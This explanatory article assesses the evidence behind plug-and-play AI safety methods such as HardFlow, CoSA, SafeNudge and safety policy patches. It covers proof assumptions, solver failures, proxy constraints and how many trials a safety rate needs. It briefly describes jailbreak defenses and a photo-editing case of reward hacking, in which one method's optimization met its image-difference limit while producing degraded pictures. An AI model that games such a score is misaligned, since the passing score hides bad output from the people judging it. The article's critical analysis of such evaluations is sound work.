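# Evidence standards for plug-and-play AI safety methods that avoid retraining

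## What plug-and-play safety methods are and what is claimed for them

A plug-and-play safety method is a component that engineers add to a trained AI model at the time of use to make its outputs meet a safety requirement. These methods appeal mainly because training a large model is slow and expensive, while safety requirements differ between customers and keep changing after deployment. Researchers have built them for image generators, robot planners, physics simulations and chatbots, and tend to advertise them in the same few words even when the methods work very differently.

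HardFlow, an algorithm from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), is a recent example. Zewe (2026) announced it on MIT's news site on 14 September 2026 in *New method enables AI for safety-critical situations*, calling it a "plug-and-play technique" that "works at deployment time", so people can apply it to pretrained generative models without retraining them. Zewe's example is a robot on a crowded factory floor, where a nearly correct path may still end in a collision with a co-worker. The developers, Zeyang Li, Kaveh Alim and Navid Azizan, published the work in *IEEE Transactions on Pattern Analysis and Machine Intelligence* the same week, having released a preprint in November 2025.

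### Base models, constraints and deployment time

The base model is the trained model without the safety method. Training adjusts the model's parameters, a large set of numbers that then stay fixed. Retraining means adjusting them again. Deployment time is the period when the model is in use or, for a single output, the moment when the model generates it.

HardFlow's base models are flow-matching models, close relatives of the diffusion models behind image generators such as Stable Diffusion. Both begin with random noise and turn it, in many small steps, into a finished sample, which may be a picture, a robot's path or the state of a fluid. In a flow-matching model the parameters θ define a velocity v at every point x and every moment between t = 0 and t = 1. The computer draws a noise vector x₀ and follows

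dx/dt = v_θ(t, x)

until t = 1, and x₁ is the sample. Chatbots run on language models, which build text by adding one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time.

A constraint is a condition that an output x must meet. When it can be expressed mathematically, it is usually written as h(x) ≤ 0. Suppose a robot must stay at least half a meter from a pillar. If d(x) is the shortest distance between the path x and the pillar, then h(x) = 0.5 − d(x) is zero or negative exactly when the path stays far enough away. *HardFlow* (Li, Alim and Azizan, 2025) writes all its requirements this way, stacking several conditions in one h and splitting an equation g(x) = 0 into two inequalities. A hard constraint is one that no accepted output may break, while a soft constraint is a preference. For example, the robot should also save energy, but it may take a less efficient path if every efficient one would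 lead to a crash.

Many safety requirements, such as avoiding "harmful advice" or keeping someone "still the same person" in an edited photograph, have no known formula. Developers then enforce a proxy constraint, a measurable condition that stands in for the actual requirement. In their photo-editing experiment, Li and colleagues set an upper limit of 0.06 on LPIPS, a neural network's score of how different two images look.

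### The main families

HardFlow is a constrained sampling method. Such methods take a trained diffusion or flow-matching model, a constraint h and often a cost to keep low, and produce one sample that should satisfy h. Soft methods penalize violations and push each step toward a lower penalty, which discourages violations without excluding them. Most hard methods use projection, which replaces a point with the nearest one that meets the constraint. They can project once, on the finished sample, or after every step, or only in the later steps. Li and colleagues argue that a single correction at the end can move the sample far from anything the model would have produced, and that correcting every step is needlessly strict because the sampler discards the intermediate points. HardFlow steers the steps but imposes the constraint only on the end point.

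Other groups have made similar claims. Cheng, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Gradient-Free Generation for Hard-Constrained Systems*, alternate extrapolation, correction and interpolation to make a pretrained flow-matching model meet constraints exactly, without fine-tuning. Utkarsh, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Physics-Constrained Flow Matching*, aim to enforce conservation laws in physical simulations because, they argue, soft penalties cannot guarantee them. *Constraint-Aware Diffusion for Scientific Applications* also uses the phrase "plug-and-play", for a framework that wraps any pretrained diffusion or flow-matching model. Its guarantee holds only in convex settings, and elsewhere the method is approximate. A region is convex if the straight line between any two permitted points stays inside it, so a floor with a pillar in the middle is not convex.

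Safety filters come from control engineering. The filter sits between a robot's controller and its motors. It takes the robot's current state s and the action that the controller proposes, together with a model of how the robot moves, and passes on the closest action that keeps the robot out of the forbidden region. One standard recipe, the control barrier function, limits how fast the robot may approach the boundary. With h(s) ≤ 0 marking the safe states, the filter allows only actions for which

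dh/dt ≤ −α h(s)

for some chosen α > 0. Deep inside the safe region that permits almost anything; at the boundary, where h = 0, it forbids any further movement outward. The controller can be any program at all, a neural network included. Gadginmath, Allibhoy and Pasqualetti (2026), in *Provably Safe Generative Sampling with Constricting Barrier Functions*, carry the idea over to generative models, with a "safety tube" around the sampling process that starts out loose, at the noise, and then tightens.

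For language models, the simplest component is a piece of text. In *Controllable Safety Alignment* (CoSA), Zhang, Elgohary and colleagues (2024) put the rules in a "safety config", a plain-language description of what the model may and may not write. It goes at the start of the system prompt, the standing instructions that a model receives before the user's first message. Their config for a game studio permits fight scenes with blood and dead bodies but no severed limbs. The model's output is ordinary text that should follow the config. An authorized person, such as a safety expert at the studio, submits the config, and the model provider reviews it and amends it if necessary. The studio's users then get an interface with the reviewed config built in. They can't access the underlying model directly, because anyone who could write their own config could write a malicious one.

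Some methods intervene in decoding, the process by which a language model chooses each next token. *Safeguarding Large Language Models in Real-time with Tunable Safety-Performance Trade-offs* (Fonseca, Bell and Stoyanovich, 2025) presents SafeNudge, a defense against jailbreaks (prompts that trick a model into harmful answers) that pairs the base model with a small classifier. The classifier reads the model's internal state as the text grows and estimates how likely the answer so far is to be unsafe. If the estimate passes a threshold τ, the program inserts a sentence, hidden from the user, that apologizes for an unsafe response and promises a safe one. The model then continues the answer from there. The program does this at most once per answer, because repeated nudges slowed generation. After the nudge, the text often turns away from the harmful answer, though far from always.

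Activation steering changes a language model's internal activations while it generates text. Each layer of the model turns the text so far into a vector of activations, a. An engineer finds a direction v in advance, commonly by averaging the activations on examples of wanted behavior and subtracting the average for unwanted behavior. During generation, the program replaces a with a + cv at one or more layers, where c sets the strength. The resulting text leans toward the wanted behavior, but the method does not rule out violations.

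In *Patching LLMs Like Software*, Arif, Murugesan and colleagues (2025) base their method on the patches that software companies release between major versions. Their "safety policy patch" is a learned prefix of 50 vectors that act as tokens but don't correspond to words. The customer adds this prefix to the start of every input. In Llama-2-7B, an open language model from Meta, each vector has 4,096 entries, so the patch contains 204,800 numbers, equal to about 0.003% of the model's parameter count. Arif and colleagues freeze the base model and train only the prefix, in two stages. First, they train it to make the base model imitate the answers of a safer reference model. Then they refine it on pairs of answers, treating the reference model's answer as better and the base model's as worse. They exclude pairs in which the difference in safety is small or even the better answer is unsafe. The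 base model still generates the text, but the patch shifts it toward what the reference model would have written.

A guard classifier is a separate model that takes a prompt, an answer or both and returns a label of safe or unsafe. The surrounding program blocks or replaces anything labeled unsafe, without changing how the main model generates text. Llama Guard is one such classifier, and Fonseca and colleagues used it to grade SafeNudge's answers.

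A method closely related to the guard generates several candidate answers and picks one. Ramesh and Huang (2026), in *Constraint-Aware Test-Time Scoring for LLM and VLM Candidate Selection*, combine a few hard checks, which every answer must pass, with softer scores, which they blend into one number per candidate. The gains were largest where the base model's first answer was often broken or unsafe, and fell to about zero, or slightly below, where the first answer was already strong. Good results on a weak base model are therefore poor evidence that the method will help a better one.

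### What "without retraining" can mean

Plug-and-play methods differ from those that build a constraint into the model during training, such as FM-RE, from Tufts University. IAIFI, an American institute for AI and physics, describes FM-RE as a flow-matching model that learns its constraint through randomized exploration. Methods that claim to avoid such training still vary considerably in how much training they involve.

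With HardFlow nobody trains anything, given a trained model. Li and colleagues keep θ fixed throughout and exclude even temporary updates during sampling. But the proviso carries some weight. In three of their four experiments (a robot arm, a ball in a maze and a fluid equation) they trained the base model themselves, and only for face editing did they take one off the shelf. For the arm and the ball they also had to fit equations of motion to the training data, because a path that the machine cannot follow is useless however well it avoids obstacles. For the arm the equation was

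sᵢ₊₁ = A sᵢ + B aᵢ + c,

where s is the state, a the action, and A, B and c come from a least-squares fit. None of this contradicts the claim. It does mean that an adopter needs a suitable generative model, a usable formula for the constraint and, for a robot, a decent model of its motion, and some of those come from data.

Safety policy patching and SafeNudge leave the base model unchanged and train a small add-on. This still requires collecting examples, training the add-on and checking the result. Arif and colleagues trained patches for toxic language, gender bias and harmful requests, each on its own data. Fonseca and colleagues trained SafeNudge's classifier on 3,900 pairs of prompts and answers. Because the classifier takes one particular model's internal state as input, a different base model needs a new classifier.

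The phrase "without re-training" misleads most easily in the case of CoSA. Zhang and colleagues use it to describe adapting a model to new safety requirements, but they fine-tune the model first because they found that ordinary models follow configs too poorly when merely prompted, even with worked examples. Their procedure, CoSAlign, derives a list of risk categories from a large set of training prompts. It then produces synthetic training data, with a language model as judge, in which each item holds a config, a prompt, a preferred answer and a rejected one. Training on those preferences changes the model's parameters, so CoSA does involve retraining, done once and in advance. After that, a new rule requires only a paragraph of text and a review.

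For a buyer, the practical difference is how much work each new rule takes. HardFlow needs a new h, whereas a patch needs fresh examples, another training run and a reference model that already behaves as the new rule demands. Zhang and colleagues similarly complain that decoding methods that rate unfinished answers with a reward function, a learned score of text quality, need a newly trained function for every new objective. HardFlow may not always leave the model unchanged, since its developers propose extending the framework so that it can update the model too, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *«هارد فلو»... خوارزمية جديدة لضبط مُخرجات الذكاء الاصطناعي تحت قيود صارمة*.

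### Six claims in one

The claim that a method "enforces new rules on existing models without retraining" combines several claims that can be true or false independently. In Li and colleagues' photo-editing task, for example, a method that returned every photograph unedited would score 100% on the LPIPS constraint, because each output would be identical to the original, but it would be useless as an editor.

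| Claim | Evidence that bears on it |
|---|---|
| It enforces the constraint | A proof, read together with its assumptions; a safety rate (the share of trials that broke no constraint) from enough trials to catch rare failures; a check that any proxy constraint tracks the real requirement |
| It keeps output quality | Scores for the base model with and without the method on the same inputs, ordinary harmless ones included |
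| It handles new constraints | Tests on constraints that nobody used in building or tuning the method or the base model |
| It works on other base models | Independent replication: tests by people without a stake in the claim, with their own implementation, models or data |
| It is cheap | Overhead, meaning the extra time, memory, energy or money compared with the base model alone, on stated hardware and with any training counted |
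| It works in real systems | Deployment evidence: measurements from the method running in the intended system, on the inputs it will actually meet |

MIT makes its most definite claims about constraints and solution quality. According to its release, reproduced in WebWire's *New method enables AI for safety-critical situations*, HardFlow "achieved perfect constraint satisfaction" in robotic manipulation, maze navigation and text-guided image editing, and consistently beat the baseline methods in solution quality. Li and colleagues also give a proof that the final sample satisfies the constraint h.

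MIT's wording about new constraints is looser. MIT says the model doesn't need to be retrained, and Asharq Al-Awsat naturally inferred, and told its readers, that the method can impose new safety, physical or task requirements on a ready-made model. Li and colleagues do have some evidence for this, since they put obstacles in the robot arm's way that conflicted with many of the paths in its training data.

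The claim about other base models goes beyond the experiments. Zewe writes about pretrained generative models in general and mentions Stable Diffusion and FLUX, two widely used image generators. Li and colleagues tested four flow-matching models, each trained for its own task, and analyzed only flow matching. They state that the approach also carries over to diffusion models that sample without added randomness, which may well be right, but they did not test it.

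MIT reports that HardFlow's computation time is "comparable to or lower than" that of most competing methods. Several of the competing methods are slow, and the comparison does not show how much time HardFlow adds to the base model.

The factory floor is an illustration. The robot experiments ran in simulation on a desktop with a high-end graphics card, which few mobile robots could carry or power. In *Embodied Foundation Models at the Edge*, Grover, Ranjan and colleagues (2026) survey what stops large models from running reliably on robots. They list eight barriers, including memory contention, heat, irregular timing and a gap in safety verification. They note that simple multi-step diffusion controllers often manage only one or two updates per second on robot hardware, which is too slow for many manipulation tasks even without an added safety method.

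## What a proof of constraint satisfaction covers

The proof that HardFlow's output meets its constraint is short and correct, but it assumes certain conditions. Anyone relying on the method needs to know whether those conditions hold when the program runs. Whether they do depends on how the algorithm works, especially its last step.

### How HardFlow steers a sample

Li and colleagues add a control term u to the flow-matching model's learned velocity v_θ, so that they can push the sample off its course at any moment:

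dx/dt = v_θ(t, x) + u(t)

Ideally, the algorithm would choose u to minimize

C(x₁) + (λ/2) ∫₀¹ ‖u(t)‖² dt, subject to h(x₁) ≤ 0.

Here C is a penalty, such as the distance between the end of a robot's path and its target. The integral adds up the pushing, so a large λ keeps the sample close to what the model would produce on its own. The constraint applies only to x₁.

This problem is too big to solve from scratch for every sample. With N sampling steps and d numbers in a sample, it has 2Nd + d unknowns, and a neural network links each step to the next. A plan for the ball in the maze has six numbers (two each for position, velocity and force) at each of 384 moments, so d is 2,304. With ten sampling steps, that makes 48,384 unknowns.

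Li and colleagues therefore borrow from model predictive control, in which a controller plans ahead, carries out only the first part of the plan and then plans again. They solve one small problem per step, using a prediction of the finished sample. Flow-matching models supply such a prediction cheaply. In the version that the experiments use, a sample at point x and time t should end up near x + (1 − t) v_θ(t, x), which amounts to carrying on in a straight line at the current velocity. One step of HardFlow then goes as follows:

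1. Take an ordinary step with the learned velocity, reaching a provisional point x̄ at time t.
2. Predict the end point from there: ȳ = x̄ + (1 − t) v_θ(t, x̄).
3. Find the end point y that minimizes C(y) + (λt²/2Δt) ‖y − ȳ‖² subject to h(y) ≤ 0, where Δt is the length of the step.
4. Work back from y to the present by setting x = t y + (1 − t) z, where z = x̄ − t v_θ(t, x̄) is the model's estimate of the noise that the sample came from.

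The search in step 3 doesn't involve the neural network because it runs over end points. A search over the current point would have to trace every small change through the network to the end of the run, and even a simple h would then permit a set of points with a very complicated shape. The robot and fluid experiments use IPOPT, an open-source solver, for the search. Li and colleagues leave the constraint out during the first half of each run because predictions are poor while the sample is still mostly noise.

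Projection during sampling, by contrast, forces the intermediate points to satisfy h as well. Li and colleagues call this needlessly strict. They also object that it rules out sampling paths that would have ended well, and that projection cannot lower a cost. Gadginmath and colleagues make a similar complaint and show a generated image of a bedroom in which projection, used to darken the lower third, left something like a strip of black tape across it.

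Both groups are promoting a rival method, and the second complaint is based on one picture. Li and colleagues' own fluid experiment is more favorable to projection. Four projection variants kept the simulated fluid within its limits in every trial, as HardFlow did, although they used more control energy.

### Why the output meets the constraint

Proposition 1 in Li and colleagues' paper states that if at least one point satisfies h(x) ≤ 0, then HardFlow's output does too. This holds because t equals 1 at the end of the run, so the formula in step 4 becomes x = 1·y + 0·z = y. The output is therefore the solver's answer to step 3, which had to satisfy the constraint.

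This argument does not depend on the neural network or the noise vector, so the result holds for a badly trained model as well as for a good one. It would also hold if every constrained step except the last were removed. The earlier steps help sample quality by gradually moving the sample to where the last correction can be small.

The argument also applies to methods other than HardFlow. With no cost C, HardFlow's last step searches for the permitted point nearest to ȳ, which is a projection. Any method that ends by projecting the finished sample has the same guarantee under the same conditions, including the crude method that generates a sample freely and corrects it once. So Proposition 1 is no reason to prefer HardFlow to projection.

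The paper's other theorems concern quality. They bound the extra cost of solving many small problems instead of the big one, assuming that the solver finds the best possible answer every time. Gadginmath and colleagues write that HardFlow's guarantee holds only up to a separate approximation error. That is unfair with regard to the constraint, because the approximations affect the cost and the distance from the model's natural output, while the last step uses h exactly as the user wrote it.

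### Whether the solver finds a permitted point

The proof takes for granted that step 3 has a solution and that the solver returns it. Either assumption can fail.

For the robot arm, h combines the obstacles, the equations of motion and the arm's current position, because a plan has to start where the arm is. Each plan covers 16 time steps, and the arm carries out eight of them before HardFlow plans again. Every new plan is a new problem with its own set of permitted points, and Proposition 1 does not connect one plan to the next. A heavy machine could follow a permitted plan and end up so close to an obstacle, and moving so fast, that no permitted plan remains. Control engineers call the missing property recursive feasibility, which means that a safe plan now ensures a safe plan exists next time. Li and colleagues defend their feasibility assumptions by arguing that u can be as large as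 necessary. A large enough u can move a sample to any permitted point, but this doesn't help if there are no permitted points.

Even when permitted points exist, a solver may miss them. Consider a single number x and the constraint

h(x) = x³ − 3x + 3 ≤ 0.

Every x below about −2.1 satisfies the constraint. A solver that starts at x = 2, where h is 5, and moves to reduce the violation will reach x = 1. There h is 1, which is still too high, and a small move in either direction raises it. The solver stops and reports failure, even though x = −3 satisfies the constraint. IPOPT is also a local solver, meaning that it improves a starting guess by using slopes near the current point. That is enough for a well-behaved convex problem. Obstacles make the arm and maze problems nonconvex, and on these IPOPT may stop at a point that violates the constraint or run out of iterations.

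Li and colleagues ran IPOPT with its default settings. They do not report how often it failed, and Algorithm 1 does not specify what to do when it fails. HardFlow's lack of violations in the arm and maze trials suggests that solver failures there were rare or harmless, but the competing methods' results show that the proof establishes little by itself. One such method, Projection-All, projects after every sampling step, including the last, with the same solver and the same h. By the reasoning behind Proposition 1, all its plans should be safe, yet it avoided collisions in only 46% of the arm trials and stayed out of the obstacles in only 22% of the maze trials.

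IPOPT may have failed to find permitted plans, the arm may not have followed the permitted plans exactly, or it may have reached positions with no safe continuation. Li and colleagues do not separate these explanations. Whatever the cause, HardFlow faced the same risks, and its better results must come from something the proposition does not cover. Perhaps its gentler steering makes the solver's problems easier. That would be an advantage, but the evidence for it is experimental.

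The program departs further from the proof in the photo-editing task. LPIPS, the image-difference score, is a neural network, and Li and colleagues do not fully solve step 3. They take 40 gradient steps on a formula that penalizes violations, raising the penalty every eight steps, and accept the result. Proposition 1 assumes a solution, but this procedure can stop before finding one. Forty steps may well be enough, and all of HardFlow's edits met the limit. However, a competing method that also ran a fixed number of such iterations left about 6% of its edits over the limit.

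If a constraint has an explicit formula, this weakness is easy to guard against. Before anyone uses the finished sample, the program can compute h for it and reject it if h is positive. This usually takes far less computation than generating the sample. The check works even if the solver failed, and it works equally well for methods with no proof.

### Whether the machine follows the plan

A check on h can't detect an error in the equations that h contains. The solver treats the fitted equations of motion for the arm and the ball as exact, so Proposition 1 covers the path that the equations predict, which may differ from the real path.

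Suppose the fit is wrong by 2 millimeters per step, always in the same direction. After eight steps the arm is 16 millimeters from its planned position, and a plan that cleared a pillar by 10 millimeters ends in a collision. Optimization makes such narrow clearances likely because the arm's cost C favors getting close to the target quickly, and the quickest permitted route around an obstacle tends to run along the edge of the forbidden region.

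The usual remedy is to add a margin by requiring h(x) ≤ −δ instead of h(x) ≤ 0, where δ is at least as large as the effect of the worst modeling error between one plan and the next. The proof then extends to the real motion if δ is a true bound. A least-squares fit doesn't provide such a bound, because it minimizes the average squared error over the training data and doesn't limit the worst error, particularly where the data are sparse. A new obstacle may force the robot into those regions.

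The experiments partly test this gap. In the fluid task, Li and colleagues planned on a coarse grid of 10 moments by 128 points, then ran the planned control through a finer simulation and checked for violations there. In the maze, a second controller steered the ball along the planned positions, so any tracking error counted against the method. These tests are sensible, but they are still simulations, and they supplement the proof with measurements.

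Gadginmath and colleagues avoid the problem in their robot experiment by constraining only the commands sent to the robot. They can limit how jerky the commands are without a model of how the robot moves. However, this kind of constraint can't express a ban on collisions, which they acknowledge would require a dynamics model.

### Whether the constraint expresses the requirement

Even a perfect solver and a perfect model of the robot ensure only that h(x) ≤ 0, and whether that makes anyone safer depends on what h measures.

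In the photo-editing task, the LPIPS limit of 0.06 is a proxy for keeping the same person in the picture. It was partly useful, since two methods that mostly exceeded it produced edits in which, according to Li and colleagues, the subject's gender seemed to change or the features no longer fit the original. But the method that combined relaxed projection with gradient guidance produced visibly degraded pictures even though its average LPIPS was 0.026, below both the limit and HardFlow's 0.048. It also had a respectable score on CLIP, a neural network that rates how well an image matches a text. Li and colleagues suspect reward hacking, meaning that the optimization found images that score well without being good.

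That finding counts against the measure as well as the competing method. If images can satisfy the LPIPS limit and still be bad, HardFlow's perfect record on the limit doesn't establish that its edits preserve identity. Li and colleagues offer example pictures, which look better than the others, but report no test in which people or a face-recognition system judged whether the edited face was still the same person.

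Gadginmath and colleagues used CLIP scores and neural classifiers to define the safe region when they tried to keep inappropriate content out of images. On several occasions, the classifier confidently rated an unsafe image as safe, so the constraint counted as satisfied and the filter did nothing. The researchers warn that a formal guarantee can hold while the intended safety property fails.

A simple formula can have the same defect. To protect a robot's motors from sudden jolts, Gadginmath and colleagues limit the average squared change in direction and speed to 1.5 over a sequence of 15 moves. An average of 1.5 allows a total of 22.5, and a single jolt can use all of it if the rest of the sequence is smooth. A limit on the average therefore gives little protection to a motor that fails at a certain peak load. A separate limit on each change would match the stated purpose better.

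Li and colleagues' arm experiment has a different gap. The generated plan records only the two-dimensional position of the arm's tip, so the constraint h cannot refer to the elbow. That is reasonable for a benchmark in which the tip moves between pillars, but on a factory floor the elbow is as likely as the tip to hit a co-worker.

### Guarantees built from barriers

Gadginmath and colleagues' theorem concerns every step of the run, because their method has to keep the sample inside the tightening safety tube throughout. In the notation used here, the tube at time t consists of all points with

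h(x) ≤ ε(t),

where ε starts large enough to include the initial noise and falls to zero at the end. Let m = ε − h be the room left inside the tube. The filter chooses the smallest push for which

m(next step) ≥ (1 − αΔt) m(this step).

With α = 0.5 and Δt = 0.01, the room left inside the tube can shrink by at most 0.5% of its current size per step. It starts at zero or above, so it can't become negative, and the sample never leaves the tube. At the end ε is zero, so h(x) ≤ 0. The result holds for nonconvex constraints and for every possible draw of random noise. This is possible because the sampler runs on a computer and the program can read the noise before choosing the push, which a robot can't do with a gust of wind.

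The program that Gadginmath and colleagues ran enforces this condition only approximately. The next value of h depends on the push in a complicated way, so they replace h with a straight-line approximation, for which the best push has a simple formula. The theorem then holds only up to the error of the approximation. If the sampler adds no noise, the error per step is of order Δt², so the total over 1/Δt steps shrinks as the steps get shorter. If the sampler adds noise, the error per step is of order Δt. Halving the step size then halves each error but doubles the number of steps, so in the worst case the total doesn't shrink.

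Gadginmath and colleagues acknowledge that they have no bound on the accumulated violation. In one image experiment, the largest single-step error ranged from 5.81 to 22.69, depending on how they scheduled the tightening, while the tolerance on the finished image was 0.005. They found no violations in the final samples, which is a good experimental result that the theorem doesn't explain. Later steps evidently corrected the earlier errors.

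The same method failed on Stable Diffusion, one of the generators that MIT's announcement mentions. Stable Diffusion is a latent model, which samples a compressed code z that a decoder D turns into a picture. Gadginmath and colleagues asked for a particular window in one corner of a bedroom and got a blurred, discolored patch. They attribute this to the decoder, which is not invertible and introduces errors of its own. That can't be the whole explanation, because their constraint, h(D(z)), applies to the decoded picture, so any code that met it would have produced a picture that met it too. Either no code decodes to that exact window, or the straight-line approximation broke down because the decoder is so nonlinear. HardFlow would face both problems on a latent model, since its h would include the decoder.

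A barrier certificate gives a broader kind of guarantee. It concerns a controller's behavior at all future times, from every permitted starting state. The certificate is a function B of the machine's state s that meets three conditions:

- B(s) ≤ 0 wherever the machine may start.
- B(s) > 0 at every unsafe state.
- B(s′) ≤ r B(s) at every other state, where s′ is the state one step later and r is a fixed number between 0 and 1.

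B is zero or below when the machine starts, and the third condition keeps it there. B is above zero in every unsafe state, so the machine never reaches one.

Such a certificate applies only to one controller and one list of unsafe states. Lv, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Ensuring Deployment-Time Safety of Neural Network Controlled Systems via Localized Certificate Repair*, study what happens when an obstacle is added afterwards. The old B may well be negative inside the new obstacle, because its construction put no condition on its sign there, and the controller was never trained to avoid that obstacle. The proof remains valid for the old list but doesn't establish safety for the new one.

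Lv and colleagues draw a box around the obstacle, keep the old controller and certificate outside it, and find a new certificate for the inside. The two certificates must fit together at the border so that B can't jump above zero as the machine crosses. They first refit only the last layer of the certificate, which is a neural network, and leave the controller unchanged. If that fails, they also adjust the controller inside the box. As a last resort, they train both from scratch there. They count only this last step as retraining, although adjusting the controller also changes its parameters.

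In all four of Lv and colleagues' simulated benchmarks, the first stage failed for the first new obstacle. Two benchmarks needed the second stage and took about a minute. The other two needed the third, and the slower of them, a pendulum, took 932 seconds. During that time, the machine has no valid certificate and must stop or depend on another safeguard. Second and third obstacles were faster, taking 11 to 86 seconds and mostly needing only the first stage. Full retraining usually failed to finish within two hours. Lv and colleagues do not account for errors in perception, the measured state or the model of the machine, but they suggest enlarging the unsafe region when bounds on such errors are available.

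HardFlow handles a new obstacle more easily than a certificate does, because the user supplies h when sampling begins and Proposition 1 applies to the new h at once. But Proposition 1 covers only one plan of fixed length, while a certificate rules out a collision at any later time. The term "provably safe" therefore offers a buyer quite different guarantees in the two cases.

### What a proof is worth, and what should come with it

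Even with so many conditions attached, a proof can cover cases that testing misses. No test campaign can try every noise vector or every starting position, and the failures that matter most may be too rare to appear in one. If the assumptions hold, Proposition 1 covers all noise vectors, and Lv and colleagues' certificates cover every path from every permitted starting state.

A proof also makes it clearer what could still go wrong. Without one, engineers may not know why a method stayed safe over many trials. Given Proposition 1, they know that if the final sample breaks a constraint, either no permitted point existed or the solver didn't return one. Both possibilities are easier to investigate than the inside of a neural network.

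For that to be useful, authors need to publish their assumptions in terms an adopter can check. For a robot, they should report the largest and average observed errors of the fitted equations, any safety margin, and which parts of the machine the constraint covers. For a proxy constraint, they should give some evidence that outputs within the limit meet the actual requirement. If the program replaces an exact condition with an approximation, they should say so in the statement of the theorem, because many readers will read no further.

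They should also publish, for each task, the share of solver calls that failed to find a permitted point, along with the tolerance and the iteration limit. They should sort collisions by cause, because a collision after a failed solve calls for a better solver or a different starting guess, while one after a successful solve suggests a problem with the model of the robot or with h. Li and colleagues could probably have extracted most of this from the logs of experiments they had already run, for both HardFlow and the projection methods.

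Finally, the algorithm needs a defined behavior for when it finds no solution. It might draw new noise and try again, which can work if a solution exists but wastes time if the permitted set is empty. It might return the least bad point it has found, in which case the constraint is no longer a hard constraint. It might return no output, which is acceptable for a photo editor. A robot arm can usually brake, but a vehicle in traffic may have no safe way to stop, so its designers would have to build and test a separate emergency maneuver. The published results should include how often the method used its fallback, since a method that brakes in a third of its trials could still have a perfect safety rate.

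## How many trials a claimed safety rate needs

HardFlow's outputs broke no constraints in any of its four main experiments. The robot arm experiment had 50 simulated trials, and a method that fails in 1 of every 20 trials on average would still have about an 8% chance of passing all 50. The strength of a perfect safety rate as evidence depends on the number of trials and how the researchers chose them.

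### The four experiments

The robot-arm task comes from D3IL, a public benchmark in which expert demonstrations steer the tip of an arm around six pillars to a target. Li and colleagues added more obstacles and ran every method 50 times. Each trial began at the same position and ended when the tip reached the target or hit something. The maze task also had 50 trials, in which a ball had to reach a goal without entering either of two forbidden regions.

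The fluid task uses Burgers' equation, a simplified model of fluid flow. Without knowing the exact viscosity, the method plans a control force that must keep the flow within ±0.8 at the start and end of the run and within ±0.4 halfway through. For photo editing, Li and colleagues randomly selected 200 celebrity portraits and edited each with five prompts, such as "A photo of an old face," which makes 1,000 edits per method.

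| Task | Trials per method | Base model alone | Best rival in the main comparison | HardFlow |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robot arm | 50 | 0.06 | 0.76 (projection in the later steps) | 1.00 |
| Maze | 50 | 0.02 | 0.88 (gradient guidance, a soft method) | 1.00 |
| Fluid equation | 50 | 0.00 | 1.00 (four projection variants) | 1.00 |
| Photo editing | 1,000 | not applicable | 0.939 (relaxed projection with guidance) | 1.000 |

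These safety rates are the same in the latest preprint and the previous one. The latest one also corrects the number of methods with a perfect record on the fluid task, which the earlier text gave as four although its table showed five.

The new appendix qualifies the maze result. Li and colleagues tested SafeFlowMatcher, a method that another group developed at about the same time. It too had a safety rate of 1.00 in the maze, but its rate on the robot arm was 0.00, which Li and colleagues attribute to the arm's more complicated obstacles. Anyone who had seen only the maze trials would have had no warning of this failure.

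### What a clean record rules out

Suppose a method fails with probability p in each trial, and the trials are independent, so that one outcome doesn't affect another. The chance of n trials without a failure is

(1 − p)ⁿ.

The usual 95% upper limit is the value of p at which this chance falls to 5%. Setting (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05 gives

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n).

The natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3, and for small p the logarithm of 1 − p is about −p, so the limit is roughly 3/n. Statisticians call this the rule of three.

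| Clean trials | 95% upper limit on the failure rate |
|---|---|
| 50 | 5.8% |
| 299 | 1% |
| 1,000 | 0.3% |
| 2,995 | 0.1% |
| 29,956 | 0.01% |

At 1,000 runs a day, a failure rate of 5.8% would mean 58 failures daily. The 5.8% is not an estimate of HardFlow's true failure rate, which may be zero, since none of the 50 trials failed. But a method with a 1% failure rate would also pass all 50 trials about 60% of the time, and at 1,000 runs a day it would fail about ten times daily.

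The standard formula for an error bar on a proportion hides this uncertainty. If s is the observed safety rate, the standard error is

√(s(1 − s)/n),

which is zero when s = 1, however small n is. A table that used it would print 1.00 ± 0.00 after five trials. Li and colleagues give a standard deviation for path lengths and computing times but no interval for safety rates. They could have written "50 of 50, 95% lower limit 94.2%", which takes up little more room.

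A test of this kind is also hard to pass. If a developer plans 299 trials to show a failure rate below 1%, a single failure is enough to fail the test. Allowing for one failure would have required 473 trials. A method that fails in 0.5% of trials, half the limit, has only a 22% chance of getting through 299 trials without a failure. To pass nine times out of ten, its failure rate would have to be about 0.035%. Developers should fix the number of trials and the number of failures they will tolerate before they start, because otherwise they can keep adding trials after a failure and stop as soon as the results look good.

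In simulation, the extra trials take little time. HardFlow takes about 0.19 seconds to plan on the robot arm and needs about seven plans per trip, so sampling for 2,995 trips would take a little over an hour on Li and colleagues' desktop, plus the time to simulate the motion. The maze would take about three and a half hours. Photo editing is slower, at 51 seconds per edit, but that experiment already has 1,000 edits. There seems to be little reason to stop at 50 trials on the two robot tasks.

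### When trials are not independent

The formula assumes that each trial is a fresh draw from the situations the safety claim covers. In the arm experiment, the starting position and obstacles stayed the same, and the trials differed mainly in the sampler's initial random noise. The 5.8% limit therefore applies only to that starting position and layout. If the arm always collided from one starting position in ten, 50 or even 50,000 trials from one of the other nine could all be free of collisions.

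The maze trials were probably close to repeats as well. The score depends on how quickly the ball reaches its goal, so widely different starts and goals would normally have spread the scores further. HardFlow's scores had a mean of 1.620 and a standard deviation of 0.010, and SafeFlowMatcher's standard deviation rounded to 0.00.

The photo experiment has more variety, but its 1,000 edits come from only 200 portraits. A face with unusual lighting might cause trouble under all five prompts. A common approximation for the number of independent trials that such data are worth is

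n_eff = n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ),

where m is the number of edits per portrait and ρ is the correlation between the outcomes of two edits of the same portrait. If ρ is 0, all 1,000 edits count and the upper limit is 0.3%. At ρ = 0.5 they are worth 333 trials and the limit is 0.9%. At ρ = 1 only the 200 portraits count, for a limit of 1.5%. HardFlow's results can't show which value is right, because with no failures there is nothing to correlate.

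Evaluations of language models have the same problem when several questions refer to one passage of text. In *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024), Evan Miller of Anthropic recommends treating such questions as a cluster when computing standard errors. He found that on popular benchmarks the clustered standard errors could be more than three times as large as the ordinary ones. A jailbreak test with 20 rewordings of each of 50 harmful requests should count as between 50 and 1,000 trials, and probably nearer 50 if the rewordings are slight.

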